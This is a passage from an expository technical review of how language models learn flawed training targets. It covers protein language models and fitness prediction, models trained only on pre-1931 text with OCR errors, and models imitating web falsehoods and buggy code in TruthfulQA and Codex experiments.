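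Choosing between the accounts requires an assumption that doesn't come from the data. Using a misspecified model, meaning one too rigid to represent p0, is one way to make such an assumption. Weinstein and colleagues proved that, for certain families of models, the best fit to p0 is closer to p∞ than p0 itself is, if the family can represent p∞ sufficiently better than it can represent p0. The advantage disappears if the family can represent p0 exactly.

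In a simulation where the sequences did follow fitness and the positions interacted, the site-by-site model did worse than a more flexible one, so rigidity does not always help. The theorem covers many simple statistical models but gives no guarantee for neural networks, so experiments are needed to find out whether real models benefit from rigidity.

### A test on real protein families

The idea is hard to test because nobody can observe p0. Weinstein and colleagues estimated it with BEAR, a statistical model flexible enough to converge on almost any distribution as the number of sequences grows. BEAR produces a range of distributions compatible with the data. The researchers counted an ordinary model as better than p0 if it ranked mutants more accurately than at least 97.5% of those distributions, and as worse if it ranked them less accurately than at least 97.5%.

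They tested the site-by-site model, EVE (a neural network that captures interactions between positions) and Wavenet (a network that predicts one amino acid after another), training each on one family of related proteins at a time. The measurements came from 37 laboratory scans and from medical records of harmful and harmless mutations in 97 human genes.

| Task and model | Better than p0 | Worse than p0 | Undecided |
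|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory scans, site-by-site | 35 | 0 | 2 |
| Laboratory scans, EVE | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Laboratory scans, Wavenet | 36 | 0 | 1 |
| Disease genes, site-by-site | 31 | 5 | 61 |
| Disease genes, EVE | 46 | 4 | 47 |

Nearly all the laboratory results agree. The results for about half or more of the disease genes were inconclusive, probably because most of these genes have only a few labelled mutations.

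The test could mislead if BEAR had too few sequences to get close to p0. In simulations with little data, the test favoured the ordinary models too often. As a check, Weinstein and colleagues compared how well the models predicted unseen sequences. BEAR beat Wavenet for 27 of the 37 scans and matched it for the other 10. They also built a model that they could adjust gradually from a rigid neural network to a fully flexible model. As the flexibility increased, the model typically predicted natural sequences better and ranked mutants worse. The rigid version ranked mutants better than p0 in 28 scans and worse in 6.

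### ProGen2: lower perplexity, lower correlation

These experiments used models of single protein families. In *ProGen2* (2022), Nijkamp, Ruffolo and colleagues, including Weinstein, looked for the same effect in language models trained on proteins of all kinds. They trained models with 151 million to 6.4 billion parameters and measured the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on held-out proteins. They also computed the rank correlation with measured fitness, averaged over scans in which most variants were one or two mutations away from a natural protein.

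| Parameters | Perplexity | Correlation with fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 151 million | 12.9 | 0.456 |
| 764 million | 11.2 | 0.505 |
| 2.7 billion | 11.1 | 0.485 |
| 6.4 billion | 9.9 | 0.476 |

The loss fell from 2.56 nats per amino acid for the smallest model to 2.29 for the largest. The correlation rose with model size at first and then fell, but it was still higher for the largest model than for the smallest. In the translation results, automatic scores also fell for the largest models while the loss kept improving, but here the models are judged against a physical measurement.

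The decline from 0.505 to 0.476 is small, and besides being bigger, the largest model used a lower learning rate and larger batches than the others. The two figures for 764 million parameters also come from different versions of that model, one of which had a longer context window. The choice of data mattered at least as much as size. The smallest ProGen2 model scored higher than the 0.443 of RITA-XL, a model of similar design with about ten times as many parameters.

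#### Variants far from any natural protein

The largest model often did best on proteins with more mutations. Nijkamp and colleagues tested four sets of such variants. For three of them, the score is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model ranks a working variant above a non-working one. For the fourth, which contains variants of part of a bacterial protein called GB1, the score reflects the measured fitness of the 100 variants the model ranked highest.

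| Protein | 151 million | 764 million | 2.7 billion | 6.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAV, a virus shell (AUC) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GFP, a fluorescent protein (AUC) | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Chorismate mutase, an enzyme (AUC) | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| GB1 (top 100) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.85 |

GB1 has few known relatives, and the effects of its mutations depend strongly on one another. Nijkamp and colleagues suggest that small models are especially bad at describing sequences very unlike natural ones. If so, a better fit to p0 can still bring a model's estimates closer to fitness, as it does early in learning from a flawed source. The evidence is suggestive at most, because it covers only four proteins and one of them shows the opposite trend.

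None of these models is known to be near the floor, because nobody knows the entropy of natural protein sequences. *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (Serrano, Ciudad and Molina, 2024) reports a plateau in training loss, but a plateau can also reflect the limits of the models. In *Learning Latent Protein Languages for Autoregressive Generation* (2026), the loss on amino acids falls as training computation to the power −0.020, so ten times as much computation lowers it by less than 5%. The fall in ProGen2's correlation therefore began while prediction was still improving, not at the limit that Weinstein and colleagues analysed.

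### Overconfidence in natural sequences

In *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a different explanation. They studied six ESM2 models, with 8 million to 15 billion parameters, on 154 scans containing almost 487,000 single mutations. Larger models gave natural proteins higher probabilities, but the 650-million-parameter model ranked mutants better on average than the 3-billion and 15-billion ones.

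The accuracy of function estimates depended on the probability a model assigned to the natural protein. Accuracy was highest when the average loss was about 1.2 nats per amino acid, which corresponds to a typical probability of 30% for the natural amino acid, and fell when the loss was higher or lower. In the moderate range around this peak, ESM2 models of all sizes did about equally well. The largest models did worse overall because their loss was below this range for more proteins.

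PTEN, a human protein that suppresses tumours, illustrates both extremes. In two scans, about 20% of its mutations were damaging and most of the rest had little effect. The smallest ESM2 model gave nearly all mutations a score close to zero, and the largest gave most of them strongly negative scores. Only the model with 150 million parameters reproduced the two groups. Its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with cell growth and 0.46 with the protein's stability, while the correlations for the smallest and largest models were below 0.3 on both.

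These correlations fall because the scores lose the differences between positions. Overconfidence alone would not lower them, since doubling every score, for instance, leaves the ranking unchanged. The largest model gave the natural amino acid a probability close to one at nearly every position in PTEN, including those that tolerate changes. Hou and colleagues tested the two parts of the task separately. Models were best at telling sensitive positions from tolerant ones at moderate probabilities. They kept getting better at ranking the 19 possible replacements at a single position as the probability rose, but every model was weak at this.

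#### The same explanation or a rival one

Weinstein and colleagues argue that a larger model gets closer to p0, but that p0 is not a distribution of fitness. Hou and colleagues instead attribute the worse fitness estimates to the model, arguing that a large model's probabilities stop reflecting the evolutionary record of a particular protein, partly because it memorises some sequences. This would lower the correlation with fitness even if natural sequences reflected fitness perfectly. This failure is more like overfitting image labels than accurately matching a flawed target.

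There is good evidence that the probabilities vary for reasons unrelated to evolution. Hou and colleagues compared five copies of ESM1v, an earlier model, that differed only in the random choices made during training. For about 10% of the proteins, the loss differed by more than 0.5 nats per amino acid between copies. For one mouse protein, Mafg, it was 1.1 in one copy and 2.3 in another, so the typical probability of the natural amino acid was 33% or 10% depending on the copy. *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* (Kantroo, Wagner and Machta, 2025) identifies repetition as another cause. If a sequence appears twice in a row, ESM2 copies amino acids from one half to predict the other and becomes almost certain of every one, even when the sequence is random and has no function.

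Hou and colleagues' main argument against the earlier theory is less secure. They measured how well ESM2 captured the evolutionary record by comparing its probabilities with those of EVE. Where the two agreed closely, the largest ESM2 model had an average correlation of 0.47 with fitness, against 0.23 where they agreed poorly. They concluded that a closer fit to the data cannot fully explain the decline. But EVE is one of the models that Weinstein and colleagues found to be better than p0, in 35 of 37 scans. A model whose probabilities move away from EVE's may therefore be memorising or getting closer to p0, and the comparison doesn't show which.

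Both explanations may apply to the same model. They differ most in what they imply about adding data. More sequences per parameter should help if large models fail because they memorise, but if p0 itself is the problem, more sequences from the same source will eventually stop helping a model flexible enough to fit them.

*Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) compared 14 small models of the same design, trained on yearly versions of one database from 2011 to 2024. The average correlation with fitness generally improved, reaching 0.38 in the best year, but it fell between 2018 and 2021 while the database grew by a billion sequences. For one well-studied enzyme, β-lactamase, the correlation rose from about 0.25 to over 0.6, so more data can clearly help. But the experiment does not settle which explanation is right, because models this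 small may be unable to fit p0 closely with any amount of data.

The moderate range may also explain why larger models do better on some proteins. According to Hou and colleagues, viral proteins are scarce in the training data, so even large models give them fairly low probabilities and have not yet passed the peak. Gordon, Lu and Abbeel likewise found in *Protein Language Model Fitness is a Matter of Preference* that the probability a model gives to the natural sequence predicts how well it estimates fitness.

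### Antibodies: modelling the unwanted cause

A rigid model filters out ancestry only by luck or good judgement. *Separating selection from mutation in antibody language models* (Matsen, Dumm and colleagues, 2026) instead models one of the unwanted influences explicitly to remove it.

Antibodies are proteins that recognise foreign substances. During an infection, immune cells mutate their antibody genes at a high rate, and cells whose antibodies bind better tend to multiply. The resulting sequences reflect both which mutations arise and which survive selection, but only the effect of selection carries information about how well an antibody works.

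Mutation produces some amino acid replacements far more often than others, because each amino acid is encoded by three letters of DNA, and some replacements need only one letter to change while others need two or three. For one antibody, the language model AbLang2, which was trained on antibodies, gave replacements that need several changes almost 100 times less probability than those that need one. It had learned a real pattern in its training data, but that pattern is a poor guide to function. The correlation between the model's predictions and the measured effect of mutations on expression, roughly how much stable antibody is produced, was 0.49 for one-letter changes and 0.30 for the others.

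Matsen and colleagues wrote the probability of each change as a product:

probability of a change = probability that it arises × selection factor

They estimated the first part separately, from damaged antibody genes that still mutate but cannot produce a working protein for selection to act on. They then reconstructed family trees of antibodies and extracted about 2 million pairs of parent and child sequences. They held the mutation part fixed and trained a neural network to estimate the selection factors that best explained the observed changes. They called it a deep amino acid selection model, or DASM.

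For example, suppose that mutation alone would produce change A in 1% of cases and change B in 0.01%. In the actual child sequences, A appears in 0.2% and B in 0.01%. An ordinary language model learns that A is 20 times as common as B. Dividing each observed frequency by its mutation rate gives a selection factor of 0.2 for A and 1 for B. So A is usually harmful, while B is harmless and is rare because the mutation seldom occurs.

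The DASM has about 4 million parameters. The table shows its correlation with measurements of single mutations in one antibody. An antibody consists of heavy and light chains, which the researchers scored separately.

| Model | Parameters | Expression, heavy | Expression, light | Binding, heavy | Binding, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASM | 4 million | 0.688 | 0.674 | 0.335 | 0.316 |
| AbLang2 | 45 million | 0.153 | −0.109 | −0.114 | −0.108 |
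| ProGen2, smallest | 151 million | 0.559 | 0.568 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| ESM2 | 650 million | 0.384 | 0.416 | 0.009 | 0.243 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AbLang2, because its correlation with expression rises to 0.34 when it is scored with a method other than the benchmark's standard one. That is still about half the DASM's correlation. The models also learned from different data, so the table alone does not show that separating out mutation caused the whole improvement. More direct evidence is that the DASM, unlike AbLang2, was equally accurate for changes that need one DNA letter to change and those that need several.

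#### Why naming the cause helped

Weinstein and colleagues proved that fitness can't be separated from history using the sequences alone. Matsen and colleagues also had the damaged genes, which show what mutation does without selection, and the starting sequences of the antibodies, which can usually be inferred from the genes that every cell inherits. An ordinary language model learns only the product of mutation and selection. Many pairs of factors give the same product, but if one factor is known, the data determine the other.

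This approach also avoids the trade-off between prediction and function. Multiplying the selection factors by the mutation probabilities predicted how antibodies will change in the body better than AbLang2 did. Given that an amino acid had changed, the median perplexity over its replacement was 4.88 for the combined model and 7.39 for AbLang2. Matsen and colleagues could therefore fit the data well and then discard the mutation probabilities, whereas a rigid model has to fit the data badly. They suspect that the DASM can be so small because it does not have to learn the mutation process.

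However, the selection factor describes what helped antibodies in the body, averaged over all the substances the donors had encountered, while a drug developer wants strong binding to one target. In tests on antibodies against influenza and the COVID-19 virus, the DASM's correlation with binding strength ranged from −0.165 to 0.279. The DASM did best of the four models on every antibody, but its correlations were mostly weak.

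Matsen and colleagues want to build a similar model for all proteins. They estimate that reconstructing the family trees for 2.6 million groups of related proteins would take about 3,000 years on a single processor, or proportionately less time on many.

### Newer and larger models

Results from later models mostly confirm that zero-shot estimates stop improving with size. arogozhnikov (2026) summarises an analysis by Pascal Notin, one of the creators of ProteinGym, in which performance levels off after about 1 billion parameters and declines after 5 billion in several families of models. *Efficient inference, training, and fine-tuning of protein language models* (2025) reports that the ESM models perform best on 94 human proteins at 650 million parameters. In *Fitness Landscape for Antibodies 2* (2025), larger models were no better at predicting antibody binding and only marginally better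 at predicting heat resistance. A small model can also match much larger ones. *No Generation without Representation* (Eris, 2026) describes a model with 309 million parameters that reaches a correlation of 0.390 on ProteinGym, similar to models that needed 50 to 200 times as much computation.

Larger models do better in some studies. *ProtLingo* (2026) reports that larger models of the standard design generally got the highest scores in its own tests. In *Boosting In-Silicon Directed Evolution with Fine-Tuned Protein Language Model and Tree Search* (2025), a program uses ESM2 to guide its search for better variants of a protein, and in most tasks it found better ones with larger versions of ESM2. But a version with 35 million parameters, trained further on relatives of the protein, usually beat even the version with 15 billion.

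Scale is more clearly useful when the goal is to produce new proteins that work at all, because natural sequences are good examples of working proteins. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* (2025) reports laboratory tests of ProGen3, a series of models with up to 46 billion parameters, in which larger models generated viable proteins from a much wider range of families.

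The largest ProGen3 model also shows that a model can have a weak zero-shot score and still have the relevant knowledge. *Introducing ProGen3*, an announcement from Profluent, the company that built the model, reports that the correlation between its scores and measured fitness rose from 0.331 to 0.673 after further training on laboratory measurements. Larger models gained more from this training than smaller ones. The further training replaces part of the original training target with the property that the developers want.

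A modest number of measurements can improve on a zero-shot score. *Linear Fitness Subspace in Protein Language Models Enables Sample-Efficient Directed Evolution* (2026) treats that score as one fixed readout of a model's internal activity, which may not suit the property an experiment measures. The best zero-shot method in its comparison had an average correlation of 0.597. A simple predictor that used the internal activity reached 0.686 when trained on 5% of the measured variants and 0.825 when trained on 50%.

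Larger models again help a little when measurements are available for training. In *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets*, Vieira, Handojo and Wilke (2025) trained simple predictors on the internal activity of models with 8 million to 15 billion parameters. Larger models generally gave better results, but the gains beyond medium size were small. The 600-million-parameter version of ESM C, a newer model, did better than the 15-billion-parameter ESM2 and almost as well as the 6-billion-parameter ESM C.

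## Old books and newspapers: language models with an early cutoff

Several groups have trained language models only on text from before a chosen cutoff date. A present-day reader can often identify errors in the text these models are trained to match, because later science and events have shown where much of the writing from a century ago was wrong. Readers are less able to spot the misconceptions they share with today's web, some of which the next section covers.

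### A model from 1930 and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to that date were out of copyright in the United States. For comparison, they trained a twin with the same design and amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of modern web text.

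Talkie scored lower than its twin on standard tests of knowledge. Many of the questions would have made no sense in 1930, and removing them roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on language understanding and work with numbers. Levine and colleagues suspect the rest of the gap comes from badly scanned pages and the different subjects old text covers.

Unfamiliar style could also lower the scores of models trained on old text, though it probably explains little of Talkie's gap. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913. Luo and colleagues tested it on HellaSwag, where a model has to pick the most sensible ending for an everyday scene. When they rewrote scenes about cooking, fishing and family life in older prose, TypewriterLM's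 accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of GPT-2 XL, trained on web text, fell from 48.2% to 41.2%. Talkie's accuracy hardly changed.

Talkie does better than its twin when answers are judged against old texts. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has 866 questions, with nearly all the answers taken from texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question describes its source, such as an American encyclopedia from 1897, and offers the authentic answer alongside three to seven others that are wrong or out of period. The table shows how often each twin gave the authentic answer the highest probability.

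| Type of question | talkie-1930 | Modern twin |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a gap in a passage | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Writing for a given period and author | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% |

The result is different again when models write their own answers. On the writing tasks, the chat version of talkie scored 32.9 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 71.7, on a scale where authentic answers average 90. A large modern model has seen old text in training, and a description of the source is enough context for it to write in that style. Modern models can also be better at matching a particular date. When the task specified a year, GPT-6 Astra's passages appeared to be 4 years too recent on average, while those of talkie's chat version appeared to be 12.6 years too recent.

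Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) points out that 1930 is talkie's cutoff, not the date of all its texts. When a question gives no date, the answer therefore draws on a mixture of writers from many decades. In an exchange reproduced in The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie predicts that steamships in 2026 will travel between London and New York in ten days, though the fastest liners of 1930 needed about five.

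### Events after the cutoff

Levine and colleagues also computed talkie's loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. The loss per byte rose for events after 1930, most steeply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This rise is another example of the leftover divergence KL(g‖p), with later history as the goal g.

Luo and colleagues built a similar test from 2,344 events in Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700 to 2025. They measured the loss on each description and separately asked the models to explain 1,744 of the events. They counted an answer as correct if it gave the right year and an accurate detail that was not in the question. The table shows the results for question-answering versions of three models.

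| Model | Cutoff | Loss before the cutoff (bits per byte) | Loss after it | Correct on events before the cutoff | Correct on later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 1.32 | 1.87 | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.23 | 1.62 | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.54 | 2.19 | 5.6% | 0.0% |

The loss of Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, stayed roughly flat over the same three centuries. The other models' loss therefore rises because of what their training text lacks, not because the later descriptions are inherently harder to predict.

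The low scores on earlier events have a different cause. Talkie could explain only about a third of the events from before its cutoff, although many of them must appear in its 260 billion training tokens. This failure is part of the reducible loss, so a larger model or more training could correct it. None of these models is close to its loss floor, so their mistakes may come from the period's texts or from the weakness of the models.

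The cutoffs are also imperfect. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An early version of TypewriterLM gave the right year for the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced that answer to the journal of the US House of Representatives, which the library catalogue dates to 1789, the year the series began. Such cases are rare in their test, but they matter for any claim that a model has predicted something that was not in its sources.

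### Scanning errors as part of the target

Nobody published digitally in 1930, so all of talkie's training text had to come from paper. Most of it came through optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts pictures of pages into characters. Older OCR programs work poorly on stained paper and complicated layouts. Levine and colleagues reproduce a page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* in which "emerald green" has become "e^merald ^reen" and some words are unrecognizable.

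In controlled experiments, models trained on conventionally scanned text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works, given the same computation. Cleaning the text with simple search-and-replace rules raised this to about 70%. These figures are averages over 63 tests of ability, so they measure how the scanning errors affect tasks other than predicting scanned text. Randomly wrong image labels slowed learning similarly.

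The garbled characters are also part of the training target. If the software turns one "the" in fifty into "tbe", a model at the floor gives "tbe" a 2% probability where "the" belongs and, at a sampling temperature of 1, writes it that often. If 2% of characters were misread at random, the earlier calculation for typing errors implies that the floor would rise by 0.23 bits per character, which is more than a third of the floor that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues extrapolated for educational web text.

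Sampling at a low temperature removes most scattered errors of this kind, as it removed blunders in chess. It helps less after a badly garbled passage, where the most probable continuation may be more garbling. It also fails when many scans share an error. For example, printers before about 1800 used a long "s" that looks like an "f", so OCR software often reads "such" as "fuch". Modern additions can become part of the target in the same way. Luo and colleagues report that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 sometimes writes "Digitized by Google".

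Developers can correct some of the text before training a model on it. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues discarded Harvard books with low scanning scores, rejoined words that the text-recognition (OCR) software had split, and deleted library stamps. Newer OCR systems, which combine image recognition with a language model, read old pages more accurately. But Levine and colleagues found that these systems tend to insert modern facts, which are harder to notice than garbled words and defeat the purpose of the cutoff. Levine's team is developing its own OCR system for historical text.

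### When the period's judgements are the goal

Some researchers want a model to learn the errors of its period. In *History LLMs*, the economic historians Göttlich, Loibner and Voth describe Ranke-4B, a family of models they trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. They want the models to reproduce the beliefs, uncertainties and moral judgements of people who did not know what would happen next. They observe that a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938 cannot forget the war that followed, and that a model trained on modern text has the same problem.

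The goal is then to match the training data, as it was for the chess network Maia. A model that corrected a false belief of 1913 would be failing at its task. But historians want to know what people thought, and the training text contains only what people published and libraries kept. Underwood and colleagues note that published writing overrepresents the elite. About 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from the collections of one university library. Even a model at the floor would therefore differ somewhat from the opinion of the whole population.

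The same output can therefore be a fault in one use and a success in another. *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), an article in the Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor, reports an analysis by Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack that found serious historical distortions in talkie. The headline calls the model racist and sexist. Racist and sexist output would rule it out as a general assistant, but a historian of prejudice would mainly want to know whether such views appear in talkie's output as often as in its sources, or more often.

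Further training complicates any answer because it can introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues taught talkie to converse with examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used a modern model, Claude, to rate its replies. An earlier version wrote in bulleted lists after this stage. Luo and colleagues were stricter and limited each of TypewriterLM's example answers to words from the historical passage it was based on, plus a short list of common function words.

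### Ignorance, false belief and unused evidence

No published test seems to measure how often these models assert superseded science or medicine. The knowledge questions in *Chronologic* come closest, since many of the answers come from reference books of the time, but the scores do not separate facts that still hold from those later overturned. This gap is surprising because a list of discarded theories would be easy to compile. Such a test would have to distinguish what people of the period did not know from what they wrongly believed.

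A good model should be uncertain when it lacks knowledge. Suppose a model trained on text from 1900 has to name the American president of 1936 and spreads its probability evenly over 20 politicians, one of whom is Franklin Roosevelt. Its loss on the true answer is ln 20, or 3.0 nats, and the entropy of its prediction is also 3.0 nats, so the uncertainty is visible in the probabilities.

A model can be confident in a false belief that is common in its training data. Most physicists in 1900 thought that light travels through an invisible medium called the ether. If 90% of relevant passages assume the ether, a model at the floor gives that view a probability of 90%. Its loss on the correct view is 2.3 nats, not far from its loss on the president, but the entropy of its prediction is only 0.33 nats.

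The ether also shows that a period's evidence can count against its beliefs. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for an effect of the Earth's motion through the ether on the speed of light and found none. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, many physicists, including Michelson, kept the ether and assumed that something hid its effects. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through it become shorter, which would cancel the expected signal. Albert Einstein's special relativity offered another explanation in 1905. Journals from before 1905 therefore contain both the measurement and a mistaken explanation of it. A model at the floor of that text would usually continue the discussion as the physicists did. Whether it could reach a different conclusion when asked depends on how it generalises, which its loss on the old text does not measure.

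Talkie can do a few things its sources don't contain. Given example programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, it solved some new problems. In one, it was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were this simple, although results improved slowly with larger models of the same kind.

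### Could a model from 1911 find general relativity?

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on text up to 1911 to see whether it could discover general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. Much of the material for the theory was available by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity and argued that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit departs slightly from Newton's predictions.

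Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that such a model would fail. There were too few observations to derive the theory by generalising from data, and its axioms could not be deduced because they were the starting point for deduction. Einstein had to invent an explanation. Zahavy considers language models structurally incapable of doing that, though they may be able to work out the consequences once someone supplies the axioms.

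The first attempts have mostly failed. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) summarises a *Nature* report on Machina Mirabilis, Michael Hla's project behind GPT-1900. Hla described to GPT-1900 the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it usually imitated the language of old physics without giving a working explanation.

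These failures are weak evidence for Zahavy's argument. GPT-1900 has 3.3 billion parameters and could explain fewer than 6% of the events before its cutoff in the test by Luo and colleagues. It may have learned too little of the physics of its day to draw conclusions from it. A success would also be hard to interpret, because the elevator experiment already contains part of Einstein's idea and later text can leak into the training data.

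张 also describes an experiment in which the data contained no old beliefs for a model to copy. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model data from simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model arrived at a different, wrong law for each system, so copying physicists' mistakes cannot be the only obstacle to finding a law.

There is also evidence that AI can produce new ideas. In May 2026, an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan regards this as a real conceptual advance because the system introduced small abstractions of its own, though it drew on ideas in the mathematical literature. The system could build on modern mathematics, so its success does not show what a model could infer from the physics of 1911.

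A fair test needs a much more capable model trained on nothing written after the cutoff, but the supply of old text limits how capable that model can be. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A cutoff of 1911 would leave less text. A later section discusses whether predicting text can require knowing more than the people who wrote it did.

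## False answers and faulty code learned from the web

People repeat many false beliefs on the web, such as that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, and post a lot of code with bugs. A base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text, learns to reproduce both wherever they are predictable. Researchers can measure these errors separately from the loss by checking answers against reliable sources and testing programs.

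### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, looked for falsehoods that models learn by imitation. Their final set has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. They tested the first batch on the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model.

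A person with internet access and about two minutes per question gave true answers to 94% of the questions they tried. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers to 58%. With the standard prompt, larger GPT-3 models did worse than smaller ones. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the model with 6.7 billion parameters answered that it will shatter into a million pieces, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The models generated their answers at a sampling temperature of zero, so random sampling does not explain the false ones.

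| GPT-3 parameters | True | Informative | Both true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

The first column is misleading on its own because evasive or irrelevant answers, such as "no comment", counted as true, and small models gave more of them. Roughly a fifth of the informative answers were true at every size (the last column divided by the one before it). Most of the decline therefore came from larger models answering the question more often, not from their answers becoming less accurate.

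But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where evasion was impossible. Lin and colleagues compared the probabilities that each model gave to ready-made true and false answers. In GPT-Neo/J, an open family of models similar to GPT-3, the 6-billion-parameter model was 12% less truthful than the 125-million-parameter one. Larger models did better when the researchers changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, so odd phrasing can't explain the result either.

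Another objection is that selecting questions that one model gets wrong makes that model look bad. On the 380 untested questions, the average truth score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.378 for the smallest GPT-3 model, 0.258 for the third and 0.284 for the largest. The published averages imply that the largest scored only about 0.14 on the other 437. Selection therefore exaggerated the largest model's weakness, but it does not explain all of the trend for larger models to score lower. The trend also appeared in the GPT-Neo/J family, which was not used to choose the questions.

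#### Later models and a flawed test

The trend soon reversed for models with a different training target. An appendix to the same paper reports that multiple-choice scores for three newer model families rose again at the largest sizes. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT further on human preferences. DeepMind had filtered Gopher's training text more heavily for high-quality, scientific sources. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if every input came with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without that step, the Anthropic model's scores fell with size, as GPT-3's had. Scores still rose slowly with size alone. A straight-line extrapolation from just three InstructGPT models reached only 48% at 10^20 parameters, compared with 95% for a person.

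High multiple-choice scores from models of 2025 or 2026 are hard to interpret because they may partly reflect the form of the answers. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner (TurnTrout) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% without seeing the questions. Lin's team explained in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* that many false options were paraphrases of one another, so a model that sees all the options can pick the odd one out. They released a version with just one true and one false answer per question, but *Judging by the Cover* (2026) found shortcuts there too, such as 25% of the true answers opening with a negation like "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. Removing the most revealing pairs left 476 questions. The 2021 results for written answers aren't affected by these shortcuts, because people judged the answers.

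Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, cite evidence that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Most of the failures they document in 2025 models are of another kind, such as invented dates of birth, discussed below.

### Bugs that follow bugs

Faulty code gives clearer evidence of imitation, because researchers can compare what a model writes with what it is able to write. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code from GitHub. They used 158 short programming problems with automatic tests and wrote a subtly faulty solution to 30 of them. They then asked Codex to solve a problem after showing it three others with solutions that were either all correct or all faulty.

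Codex wrote worse code after the faulty solutions than without them, and the gap grew with model size. Telling it to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger versions still wrote correct code more often than smaller ones, with or without the faulty solutions.

The faulty examples might have confused the model simply because they were unusual. Chen and colleagues doubt this had much effect, since GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they chose typical bugs, such as counting one step too many.

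Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, also found that performance dropped sharply when the code to be completed contained a potential bug. This is weaker evidence of imitation than the Codex experiment, where the faulty solutions belonged to other problems and the model could have ignored them. Here the suspect line is part of the program the model has to finish, so the model may fail because it overlooks the line or can't work around it.

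### Inferring the author from the prompt

To minimise the loss, a model has to estimate what text will follow a prompt, and that depends on who is likely to have written it. Mistakes in the prompt suggest a careless author, who is more likely to make further mistakes, so an accurate estimate assigns them a higher probability.

Imagine that 80% of programmers are careful and put a bug in 5% of their functions, while the other 20% are careless and put one in 40%. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the author of a prompt is careless:

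P(careless | prompt) = P(prompt | careless) · P(careless) / P(prompt)

For a prompt with three faulty functions, the product is 0.4³ × 0.2 = 0.0128 for a careless author and 0.05³ × 0.8 = 0.0001 for a careful one. The probability that the author is careless is therefore 0.0128/0.0129, or 99.2%, and the chance of a bug in the next function is 0.992 × 40% + 0.008 × 5% = 39.7%.

| Functions in the prompt | Probability that the author is careless | Probability that the next function is faulty |
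|---|---|---|
| none | 20% | 12.0% |
| three correct | 5.9% | 7.1% |
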